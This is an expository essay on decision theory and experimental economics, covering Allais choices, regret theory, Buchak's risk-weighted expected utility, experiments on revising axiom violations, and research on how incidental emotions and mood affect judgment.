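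The economist John Harsanyi, whose argument for adding up people's utilities was Diamond's target, replied in 1975 that valuing artificial lotteries would lead to very counterintuitive policies. Another objection, that a toss changes nothing that matters because exactly one child gets the treat either way, assumes that a chance matters only because of what it is a chance of. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* defends the opposing view and uses it to explain why a lottery seems the best way to allocate an indivisible good. The mother needs only a modest version of that view, because her reason is about the procedure. If she found out that the coin had two heads, she would think she had treated Benjamin unfairly, even though the treat went to a child she was happy to give it to.

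### After the coin lands

The coin lands heads. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and she is about to give it to Abigail. If she accepts this argument, she will have to accept it after every toss, and nobody will ever get the treat.

Machina thinks the mother can answer that Benjamin has had his chance. Benjamin's argument depends on the assumption that she must ignore the past and consider only the options still open. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism (moral philosophers use the word for something else). It implies that the value of what happens after heads can't depend on what would have happened after tails. Machina objects that this is already a form of independence, which the mother never accepted. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls Machina's argument "quite compelling".

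Under the repaired description, she doesn't need to reject the assumption. Giving Abigail the treat now is worth 12 because it follows a fair toss, and another toss would add nothing.

Real people are less likely than Machina's mother to stick to their original choice. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants divided lottery tickets between two equally deserving parties. In the paper's example, household A already holds 10 red tickets, which it did nothing to earn, and the participant divides 10 blue ones between A and household B. Most people give all the blue tickets to B, so that each household has a 50 percent chance of the prize. When they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again, most split them equally. If they always do this, A's chance at the outset is 75 percent rather than 50,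 because it wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

One explanation is that these people want equal chances overall but fail to stick to their plan. If so, they should welcome the chance to make their first division final. About 40 percent of participants preferred this, while about 30 percent preferred to stay free to change it. But people who tended to switch were disproportionately among those who wanted to stay free, and some of those who preferred a final division may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. When the researchers asked for complete instructions in advance, many participants gave all their tickets to the disadvantaged party and asked for an equal split if one of those tickets won.

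Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to share equally whenever the difference between people is a matter of luck. People who follow this rule planned the second division all along, so they are not changing their minds. However, the rule gives household A a second chance after its own tickets have lost, and it would require the mother to keep tossing. Her reason for the first toss doesn't support a second one, because Benjamin has already had the chance that the first toss was meant to give him.

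### The Allais choices

The best-known violation of independence involves only the chooser. In 1953 the French economist Allais published a pair of choices, now usually described in dollars. Someone chooses between A and B, then, for a separate prize, between C and D, and then draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
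| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. Yet the two choices differ only in the last column, where the options within each choice pay the same amount. If u is utility, choosing A implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and choosing D implies that the first amount is smaller.

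Regret could explain these choices. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and will probably regret it deeply, whereas someone who takes D and wins nothing can tell herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* suggests that expected utility theory may seem to fail in cases like this because describing the outcome only in money leaves out the regret a person feels on learning that another option would have paid more.

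Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden turned this into a rule in 1982. They begin with the pleasure that each result would bring if it simply arrived, without anyone having chosen it. A person comparing two options then does the following:

1. In each state of the world, subtract the pleasure she would get from the second option from the pleasure she would get from the first.
2. Transform the difference with a function Q, which treats gains and losses of the same size symmetrically.
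3. Multiply by the probability of the state, and add up the results.
4. Choose the first option if the total is positive and the second if it is negative.

If Q leaves the differences unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. For someone who hates regret, Q makes large differences count more than proportionately, for example by squaring them and keeping the sign.

Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 8 and $5 million has a utility of 10. Ordinary expected utility favours B, at 8.12 against 8. Squaring the differences in utility gives 0.01 × 64 = 0.64 in favour of A from ticket 1, and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 in favour of B from tickets 2 to 11, so she takes A.

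But the same sum applies to C and D, because the last column contributes nothing to either comparison, so she should take C. The regret explanation works only if C and D depend on separate draws, so that someone who takes D and loses would usually not have won the million with C either. The totals are then about 8.9 in favour of D and 6.3 in favour of C. In the table above, one ticket determines the outcome of both options, so anyone who sees it and still chooses A and D needs a reason other than regret.

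### Paying to avoid regret

Regret can also make people choose a plainly worse option. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of lotteries from a 1992 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, with the payoffs tripled and converted to euros.

| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
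| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |
| L1 minus L2 | −9 | 21 | 9 | −30 |
| Squared, keeping the sign | −81 | 441 | 81 | −900 |

Both lotteries have a 20 percent chance of paying €30. L1 has a 42 percent chance of paying €9, and L2 only a 38 percent chance. L1 therefore dominates L2, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given amount and more likely to reach one of them. Its expected value is €9.78, against €9.42 for L2. But if the pleasure of money is proportional to the amount, multiplying the bottom row by the probabilities gives:

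−14.58 + 88.20 + 34.02 − 180 = −72.36

The total is negative, so the regret rule favours L2. In the 1992 experiment, 42 percent of the 90 subjects chose it.

People who chose L2 avoided the worst regret, which comes in state 4, where someone holding L1 gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. They did not avoid regret altogether, because L2 turns out to be the worse choice 62 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for L1. Choosing L2 gives up 36 cents on average, a small loss if missing €30 would spoil her evening.

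Regret can also make a person's preferences cyclic. Suppose three lotteries depend on three equally likely states. X pays 0, 10 and 20, Y pays 10, 20 and 0, and Z pays 20, 0 and 10. Each offers the same chances of the same amounts, but if she squares the differences between payoffs, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Herweg and colleagues report that in a 1991 experiment with other lotteries, 21 percent of 100 subjects made cyclic choices in the direction regret would explain. The cycle disappears if we count winning nothing when she could have had 20 as a different and worse outcome for her than winning nothing when she could have had 10. This is Maurice's defence again, and it depends on how good the case is for counting regret.

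It is hard to know how many people choose L2 because of regret. In a test of four axioms, Herweg and colleagues showed 237 people which payoffs went together, and 52 percent chose a dominated lottery at least once in two opportunities. Another 112 people saw each lottery's payoffs in increasing order with their probabilities, and none chose a dominated one. The list made the dominance obvious, but it left out which payoffs went together, so nobody could foresee missing €30 in state 4. Either confusion or regret would explain the difference.

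In earlier experiments, Battalio and colleagues (1990) and Harless (1992) kept that information and changed only the layout. They found much weaker signs of regret when subjects read about payoffs in words than when they saw them side by side in a table. This suggests a framing effect, because someone with good reason to fear regret has that reason under either layout. But Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference between their own table and a verbal version, so the layout may matter less than the earlier results suggest.

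Even when the regret is real, it is a different kind of reason from fairness. It is a bad feeling that forms part of the outcome, along with the money, and it depends on her finding out what she missed. If she would never learn which state had occurred, she would have little reason to give up 36 cents. She may also think the feeling foolish, since the draw was random and L1 was the better bet. Avoiding it can still be sensible, just as a person who is afraid of flying can sensibly take the train while wishing she weren't afraid.

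One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the person would take a pill that removed the concern. Many gamblers who fear regret would take it and then choose L1. The mother would presumably refuse a pill that stopped her caring whether Benjamin had a fair chance. Until she gets the pill, a gambler who would take it still has reason to choose L2, but an adviser would be wrong to conclude that she values L2 for its own sake.

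### Caring about the spread

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends choosing A and D without appealing to any feeling. Briggs (2015), reviewing her book *Risk and Rationality*, describes her theory as a rival account of ideal rationality rather than a description of how people choose. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose, but denies that it is the only one.

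Expected utility theory already allows for some caution, because a second million may be worth less to a person than the first. Buchak thinks the person may also care about how a gamble's results are spread, even after settling how much each result is worth to her. She will face the gamble once and get one result, not the average. Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ over how much of a guaranteed minimum to give up for a chance of something better, since this is a question about how to pursue their ends.

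Her formula is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person r(p) might be p², so that an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. With the same utilities as before (0, 8 and 10), the Allais options are worth:

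- A: 8
- B: 0.99² × 8 + 0.10² × 2 = 7.86
- C: 0.11² × 8 = 0.097
- D: 0.10² × 10 = 0.100

She chooses A and D, whether or not C and D share a ticket. She would never choose L2, because the formula depends only on the chance of reaching each amount, and L1's chance is at least as good for every amount. The formula also gives the mother no reason to toss a coin. If the treat is worth 10 whichever child gets it, the worst result of a toss is 10 and no result is better, so the toss is also worth 10.

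### Choosing in stages

Critics reply that such a person will defeat her own plans. Suppose she learns whether her ticket is one of the first 11 before she has to choose. If it is, she chooses in both Allais problems between a certain $1 million and 10 chances in 11 of $5 million. She abandons her preference for D over C if she would take the million, and her preference for A over B if she would gamble.

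With these numbers she gambles, because the certain million is worth 8 and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 10, or about 8.26. Before the draw, $5 million was an unlikely best case and she gave it little weight, but now it is the probable result. In the first problem she therefore ends up with B, although she preferred A at the start and would have paid to commit herself to it. Someone who maximises expected utility never needs to pay for such a commitment.

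She can give the same answer as the mother, that she need not ignore the past. But the mother can say what the past has given Benjamin, while it is less clear what this woman gains from having once been likely to draw one of tickets 12 to 100. She could still keep to her original plan because she judged it best, which takes resolve but is not absurd.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the objection fails however we interpret her attitude to risk. If she values a safe prospect for itself, a change of prospects gives her a reason to choose differently, and nobody has shown that she is failing by her own standards. If she values prospects only for their possible results, she can avoid the damaging sequences of choices without becoming an expected utility maximiser. This is a good defence against the charge of irrationality, though she has to plan more than other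 people do.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, raises a different difficulty about how a person divides up her decisions. Suppose the cautious woman can toss a coin to win 25 units of utility or lose 10. By her formula, one toss is worth −10 + 0.25 × 35 = −1.25, so she declines. A package of 100 such tosses is worth about 650 to her, not far below its average of 750, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out. She therefore accepts all 100 tosses if she considers them together but turns down every one if she considers them separately.

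Thoma argues that, on common assumptions about rational choice over time, the woman should judge whole courses of action. Because life contains many gambles, Buchak's theory then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility. If she may instead draw the boundaries of a decision wherever she likes, her caution depends on how she frames that decision and no longer reflects a steady attitude to risk.

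## Do people stand by their inconsistent choices once they see them?

People correct some inconsistent choices once they see them and stand by others, depending on which rule they broke and how the experimenter asks. Many people who break transitivity change their choices to fit it, but far fewer do so when they break independence. Many people leave the conflict unresolved, and it is hard to tell whether they disagree with the rule or have not understood it.

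Consistency axioms alone cannot separate good reasons for choosing differently from bad ones, so Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1986 that the person making the choices should decide. Fisher calls their proposal the reflection test. If someone would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as versions of one problem, she should choose the same way under both, even if she never gets the chance to reflect. Kahneman added in 2000 that she should consider both problems and judge whether their differences are "sufficiently consequential to justify different choices". Hausman easily passes this test when he wants coffee at breakfast and beer after mowing the lawn, but someone who switches programmes between the two descriptions of the disease problem probably fails it.

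The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a similar standard in 2010 that applies to any axiom. As Herweg and colleagues explain it, researchers should show people the axioms and point out where their choices violate them. If people then revise their choices, they consider the original ones irrational. If they stand by their choices, those choices are rational by their own judgment, and the axiom may be a poor standard for them. The same pair of choices can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another.

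### The first experiments

Leonard Savage made the Allais choices, which violate his own theory, when Allais put the problems to him in 1952. He later reversed his preference and said that in doing so he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Allais thought the original choices were not an error.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people problems designed to make them break the axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them choose again. They tended to find transitivity compelling and to want to correct their violations of it. However, people discussing their choices with an expert may agree with him out of politeness.

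In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices in problems like Allais's, showed them written arguments for and against what they had chosen, and let them reconsider. Few changed their choices. After results like this one, most researchers came to regard violations of the axioms as real preferences, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026). Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with larger samples in 2024 and 2025, and Bayle and colleagues report that people again kept violating independence after reading Savage's argument for it.

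### Choosing the rules before the gambles

In their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they accepted independence as a general rule. Slovic and Tversky had never asked this.

In the first stage, the students looked at pictures of rules in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if a student picked transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, the rule would give her A rather than C. Any of these decisions might determine her payment, so she had a reason to pick only the rules she trusted.

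Six of the 18 rules were standard axioms, six were their opposites, and six were meaningless. One of the opposites, for example, gave C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck call the opposites control axioms and used them to detect students who would accept any rule to please the experimenter or save effort. Students picked the standard axioms about 85 percent of the time and the opposites about 10 percent.

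In the second stage, the students chose between lotteries, many of which had led people to break the axioms in earlier studies. One problem offered a 20 percent chance of $10 or a 40 percent chance of $6. Another added a third option, a 20 percent chance of $7, which is worse than the same chance of $10. A student who takes the $10 lottery from the longer menu and the $6 lottery from the shorter one violates condition alpha, which economists also call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Students were no better at following the axioms they had picked than the ones they had not. They broke the first group 30 percent of the time and the second 24 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

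In the last stage, each student saw every rule she had both picked and broken, next to the choices that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option she did not choose changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
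| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | If she chooses A over B once, she always does | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | She takes the lottery with the better chances of reaching each amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | Mixing the same possibility into both lotteries changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing one shared possibility with another changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
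| All six axioms | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, students made some other change. When they resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard axiom by changing one or the other, they kept the axiom 79 percent of the time. When the conflict was with a rule opposite to an axiom, they kept the rule only 36 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by people's own standards, but they don't claim that this is usually the case in general.

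### Which rules people defend

The overall figures combine axioms with very different results. They also give extra weight to students who broke several rules and to rules that several problems tested. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data, giving equal weight to each student who had broken a given rule, and compared each axiom with its opposite. Only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were students significantly more likely to correct their choices for the axiom than for its opposite. Bayle and colleagues found no good evidence that students regarded violations of independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency as mistakes.

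That is not evidence that students reject these four axioms. Students corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency, the highest rate in the table, but they violated its opposite only seven times, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. Branch independence had 22 violations and its opposite had eight, and the difference between them is significant by Nielsen and Rehbeck's own statistical method.

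The evidence about independence is better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. People who had picked independence and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 31 percent of the time. The rate was also 31 percent for people who had picked the opposite of independence, broken that, and then changed their choices to fit it.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment, with 451 Americans online, on irrelevant alternatives alone. On average, participants corrected 21 percent of their violations if they had picked the axiom and 7 percent if they had picked its opposite. The difference replicated, but participants left most violations uncorrected. At least 29 percent of participants picked both rules, since 78 percent picked the axiom and 51 percent picked its opposite. The two rules require opposite choices, so many participants may have misunderstood them.

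### When people may reject a rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the 2022 experiment had made the axioms look too attractive, and changed it in several ways:

- They left out the opposites, because an ordinary rule may look better beside an absurd one.
- They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of decision rules.
- They showed which payoffs went together, as in the regret lotteries, so that people could see what they might miss.
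- They let everyone reconsider every axiom, whether or not she had picked it or broken it, and showed her all the relevant choices together.

The axioms were less popular under these conditions. Of the 237 participants, 83 percent picked dominance and 68 percent transitivity, but only 54 percent picked consistency and 40 percent branch independence. (The experiment did not include the independence axiom itself.)

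Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. With four axioms per participant, there were 948 cases. There was no violation in 59 percent of them, and in 16 percent the person's behaviour was too mixed to classify. The remaining quarter were clear violations, about 70 percent of them intentional and 30 percent mistakes.

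Fewer than half of the participants were consistent enough across the four axioms for Herweg and colleagues to classify them individually. Of those, 24 percent never broke an axiom, 24 percent broke axioms only by mistake, and 52 percent broke them only intentionally. The last group made up only about 23 percent of all participants.

"Intentional" is also a strong word for some of this behaviour. A woman who does not pick transitivity, violates it and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator. She may reject transitivity, but she may also be tired, or she may agree with it and prefer to make her own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who already expects to follow a rule has little reason to have the rule determine her choice. The clearest rejections, about 29 percent of the intentional violations, come from people who first picked an axiom and then dropped it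 after seeing what it implied.

### Asking about the choices themselves

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ran the experiment closest to Tversky and Kahneman's test. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, they asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for their retirement, without mentioning rules. The students faced the same choices in several forms. For example, one screen might show an investment as two chance events in a row, and another might show it with the probabilities already multiplied out.

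When a student had chosen differently in two forms of a problem, the researchers showed her both choices on one screen and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. They also showed her some pairs in which her choices already matched, to test whether people change their answers merely because someone asks about them.

The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later made their choices match in 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already matched. At the start, their choices conflicted in 22.4 percent of the places where a conflict was possible. By the end of the second session, this had fallen to 8.4 percent.

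One kind of inconsistency did not decline, going from 13.9 percent to 14.2 percent. In these cases, students chose differently between two investments at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment at 35. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the students may have anticipated regret, or compared their results with what the safe investment would have paid. Like Machina's mother, these students did not accept that only the options still open should matter.

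When the students kept different choices, they explained 57 percent of the time that the situations were different enough, and 25 percent of the time that some of the options were equally good. When they revised, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. A student who says her wants changed has not admitted an error, because her first choice may have been right for her when she made it.

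Fisher cites studies by Frisch (1993), Kühberger (1995), and Stanovich and West (1998) in which people who had considered both versions of a framing problem typically gave matching answers. This suggests that most people do not regard a change of wording as a reason to choose differently, but it does not show which of their original choices was the mistake.

### Why the results differ

Nielsen and Rehbeck disagree with Herweg and colleagues in large part because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2022 experiment offered revisions only to people who had picked an axiom and then broken it. That suits a test of whether people live up to axioms they accept, but it leaves out everyone who never accepted them. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to people who had picked the axiom at the start, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30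 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only those who first picked the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

This does not explain the whole difference. In the 2022 experiment, students who resolved a conflict with transitivity almost always did so in its favour. In the case of consistency, the remaining difference arises partly because the two teams tested different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people made the same choice when they faced the same two lotteries again. Herweg and colleagues changed which payoffs occurred together while keeping each lottery's probabilities the same. A person who fears regret has a reason to switch in the second test but not in the first.

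How the lotteries were displayed mattered less than one might expect. Herweg and colleagues showed 112 people only plain lists of payoffs and probabilities, as in the 2022 experiment, and the intentional share was still 83 percent for transitivity, 71 percent for consistency and 87 percent for branch independence. This makes their main result more robust, but it also weakens the case that people stood by these violations because of regret, since the lists didn't show what they would miss out on.

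The opposites may also have affected how often participants picked the standard axioms, which was about 85 percent of the time when the opposites were present and 61 percent when they were absent. Benjamin and colleagues worried that the 2022 design encouraged people to endorse the axioms without giving them any reason to resist. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the opposites.

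Bayle and colleagues emphasise that some violations are hard to recognise. Spotting a violation of dominance, independence or branch independence may require combining several probabilities, whereas a violation of transitivity is easier to see. Dominance is the clearest example. In the 2022 experiment, 90 percent of students picked it, more than any other axiom, yet they left almost half of their violations unchanged. It is hard to believe that so many people wanted the worse lottery, especially as nobody chose a dominated lottery from Herweg and colleagues' plain lists. Students who kept one had probably not understood what was wrong with it.

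Difficulty explains violations of independence less convincingly. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent, compared with 27 and 30 percent for people with above-average scores. If people violated independence only because they were confused, higher scorers should have sided with the axiom more often once they saw the conflict. The results fit better with the view that some people understand independence and reject it. This is only a correlation, though, and people who dropped the axiom also took longer to decide, which could mean either careful thought or confusion.

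### Can revision show that a choice was a mistake?

People may revise their choices just to look consistent. The best evidence is that people in the online experiment changed almost a third of their conflicting choices to satisfy the opposite of independence, a rule there is no good reason to follow. They seem to have done so just because they had picked the rule earlier. The matching pairs in the Cornell experiment show that students did not change their answers whenever someone asked, but they do not rule out this pressure, because students whose choices already matched had no inconsistency to remove.

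Benjamin and colleagues had a better check, which compared each student's choices across two sessions. If revising helps people find out what they really want, a student's final choices in the two sessions should agree more than her first choices did. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement was 72.5 percent for first choices and 77.7 percent for final ones. So revision seems to have brought them modestly closer to stable preferences. But a student can remove the conflicts within each session and still settle on different choices in each.

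People may sometimes revise choices that were not mistakes. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants remarked that the choices she switched were the ones she had found hardest to make. She may have had no preference between those lotteries and used the rule to decide. If so, her revised choices were no better than her original ones.

A failure to revise is just as ambiguous. People may leave a conflict alone because they misunderstand the rule, or because they are tired. In one version of the 2022 experiment, students had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, so they picked more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33 percent of conflicts alone the first time they reviewed a given axiom and 65 percent the last time. They are unlikely to have come to reject the axioms within an hour.

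Fisher's deeper objection is that seeing two descriptions together may change how people understand each one, even when they are alert and under no pressure. Suppose a recruiter at first reads the basketball player's percentages as minimums, and so rates him higher when told the percentage of shots he made than when told the percentage he missed. When she sees the two descriptions side by side, she reads both figures as exact and concludes that she should have given the same rating both times, although her ratings were reasonable given how she first read the figures. She may not notice that her reading has changed, so asking her about it may not help.

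Fisher presents this as a possibility that researchers still need to test. If it is right, a choice that was reasonable when the person made it will sometimes be classed as a mistake under the reflection test. An experimenter could reduce this risk by including the word "exactly" from the start, though participants might still infer other things from the wording.

Even someone who understands both versions and feels no pressure may stand by a bad reason. The collector who hates owning a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen would probably look at his cycle of preferences and keep it. He is rational by Gilboa's standard. The reflection test requires no list of acceptable reasons because it accepts any reason, good or bad, that a person still holds after thinking about it.

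## Which emotions should influence a choice?

An emotion should influence a person's choice if it gives her accurate information about her options or changes how she will experience them. Psychologists usually ask the simpler question of what caused the emotion. They can test the answer without having people defend their choices, which the reflection test requires. But the cause alone does not always show whether the emotion's influence is a bias.

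George Loewenstein and Jennifer Lerner distinguished three kinds of emotion that affect decisions. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a sailing trip.

- Expected emotions are the ones she predicts she will feel later, such as misery if she gets seasick or regret if she stays at home.
- An integral emotion is one that the decision itself makes her feel now, such as fear when she reads the weather forecast.
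- An incidental emotion is one that she feels now because of something else, such as irritation about a parking fine.

Psychologists usually call an emotion's influence on a choice a bias only when the emotion is incidental. Her expected emotions are part of what the trip would be like, so any theory of choice can count them, even if she predicts them badly. Her fear is a response to the trip. *How much Fear?*, a study of preferences about wildlife conservation, describes such fear as a useful signal to be careful. Her feelings about the parking fine are incidental because the fine has nothing to do with sailing.

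### Reading a feeling as evidence

In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore explain that people often judge something by asking themselves, without quite noticing, "How do I feel about this?" and taking whatever they are feeling as a response to it. This is how a parking fine can affect a decision about sailing. The habit is reasonable, because feelings that arise while someone thinks about a thing are often about that thing. Moods are the most likely to mislead, since people rarely attend to where a mood came from. People usually know what they are angry about, so anger may affect unrelated decisions most once it has faded into irritation with no obvious cause.

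How much weight an emotion deserves depends on its source. Suppose a father interviews a childminder, feels uneasy, and knows nothing else about her. On an ordinary day he feels uneasy with 60 percent of unsuitable childminders and 20 percent of suitable ones. If half of all applicants are unsuitable, his unease raises the probability that this one is unsuitable from 50 to 75 percent. But if he has hardly slept, he might feel uneasy with 90 percent of unsuitable childminders and 85 percent of suitable ones. His unease then raises the probability only to 51 percent, so he should almost ignore it.

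In two experiments published in 1983, Schwarz and Clore tested whether people make this kind of allowance. In the first, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their past, then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. The experimenters had told some students beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about it. A rival theory held that a sad mood lowers such ratings by bringing other sad memories to mind. If so, what students were told about the room should make little difference.

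The story about the room made a difference only to the sad students. Those who could blame the room discounted their sadness, while those who felt sad in a supposedly cheering room gave it extra weight. Schwarz and Clore had expected something like this because they thought people look harder for an explanation when they feel bad.

In the second and more famous experiment, interviewers telephoned students at the University of Illinois, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported more satisfaction on the sunny days. But the difference disappeared when the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from out of town, first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Again, the question changed only the answers of people in the worse mood, in this case those called on rainy days.

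### Does the weather matter?

Much larger studies have not found the difference between sunny and rainy days. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, describes an Australian survey with 90,000 observations that found practically zero effect and an American survey with a million respondents that found none. He points out that the original effect, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was implausibly large. The gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed is only about 1.5 points. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, adds that researchers have mostly failed to find that weather affects mood at all. Replication Index, a blog critical of Schwarz's work, reports that a major attempt to replicate the 1983 finding failed in 2017.

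Unlike the surveys, the original study used days when the weather was likely to affect people strongly. Simonsohn doubts that this explains the failures to replicate the effect. The 1983 effect came from the rainy days, which resembled the days before them, and the American researchers found no larger effect when the weather was unusual for the season. Survey respondents may also have already blamed their mood on earlier questions in a long survey, but the Illinois students had also had hours before the phone call to blame theirs on something else.

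Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and that the surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be right. But if rain barely changes how satisfied people say they are, asking about the weather had little effect to remove. The best-known evidence that people discount a mood once they know its source would then be weak. The soundproofed-room experiment does not depend on the weather, but it is only one experiment. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one failed attempt for each of two later studies that also led people to misattribute their feelings.

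### Disgust, sadness and a set of highlighters

Incidental emotions can also affect choices about real goods and money. *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) describes an experiment with 199 people who believed they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, each watched a four-minute film clip of a boy's mentor dying, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. In the second, half of them were given a set of highlighter pens and chose between keeping it and selling it at each of 28 prices. The others chose between receiving the set and receiving the same sums of money. One of each person's 28 choices, picked at random, determined what they took home.

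After watching the fish film, owners wanted an average of $4.80 to give up the set, while non-owners treated it as worth $3.70. Economists call a gap in this direction the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and eliminated the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners' price, so non-owners valued the set more than owners did. No participant guessed that the researchers were testing whether emotions from the film would affect the prices.

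Lerner and colleagues explain the results by proposing that each emotion triggers its own goal. Disgust makes people want to get rid of things and avoid taking in new ones, while sadness makes them want to change their circumstances, whether by selling something or by acquiring it. If people had simply read a bad feeling as evidence of a bad product, sadness should have lowered both prices.

With about 33 people in each group, the experiment was small, and the rise in the non-owners' price was only just statistically significant. The sadness effect has held up in a later replication, which together with the original gives an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The broader record is worse:

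- A meta-analysis covering 50 studies of incidental disgust and moral judgment found that disgust made people's judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. After a correction for publication bias, the effect was zero.
- Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three earlier experiments with 1,239 participants in total and found that disgust had no effect on unethical behaviour.
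- Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, tested the theory behind the 2004 predictions by repeating three older studies with 780 Americans. The published recommendation of their paper, Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024), gives the verdict in its title.

Incidental emotions probably affect some choices, but that doesn't mean a passing feeling has much influence on every judgment that follows it.

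### The attribution test

The 1983 experiments suggest a test of whether an emotion's influence is a bias by the person's own standards. The experimenter makes her aware of where the feeling came from, changes nothing else about the choice, and sees whether the influence fades. If it does, she was probably treating the feeling as evidence about her options and stopped when she learned that it had another source. Unlike the reflection test, this test doesn't confront her with an inconsistency, so she is under less pressure to look consistent.

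If the influence persists, the result is harder to interpret. In *The disgust-promotes-disposal effect* (2012), Han, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave people a closed box of office supplies and let them swap it for another closed box. In the first experiment, 51 percent of those who had seen the toilet film swapped, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen the fish film. In the second, half of the 120 participants read a warning before choosing that an unpleasant film could make them want to get rid of things, that a pleasant one could make them want to keep things, and that they should try not to let either influence them.

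| Film | Exchanged the box, no warning | Exchanged the box, after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 33% | 31% |
| Fish | 14% | 38% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the warning did not work, because disgusted students exchanged the box about as often with it as without it. Students who had seen the fish exchanged more often when warned, perhaps because the warning implied that the "pleasant" fish would make them cling to their box and they overcorrected. As a result, among the warned students, those who had seen the toilet were no more likely to exchange than those who had seen the fish, which could be read as a sign that the warning worked. With about 30 students in each group, it is hard to say more.

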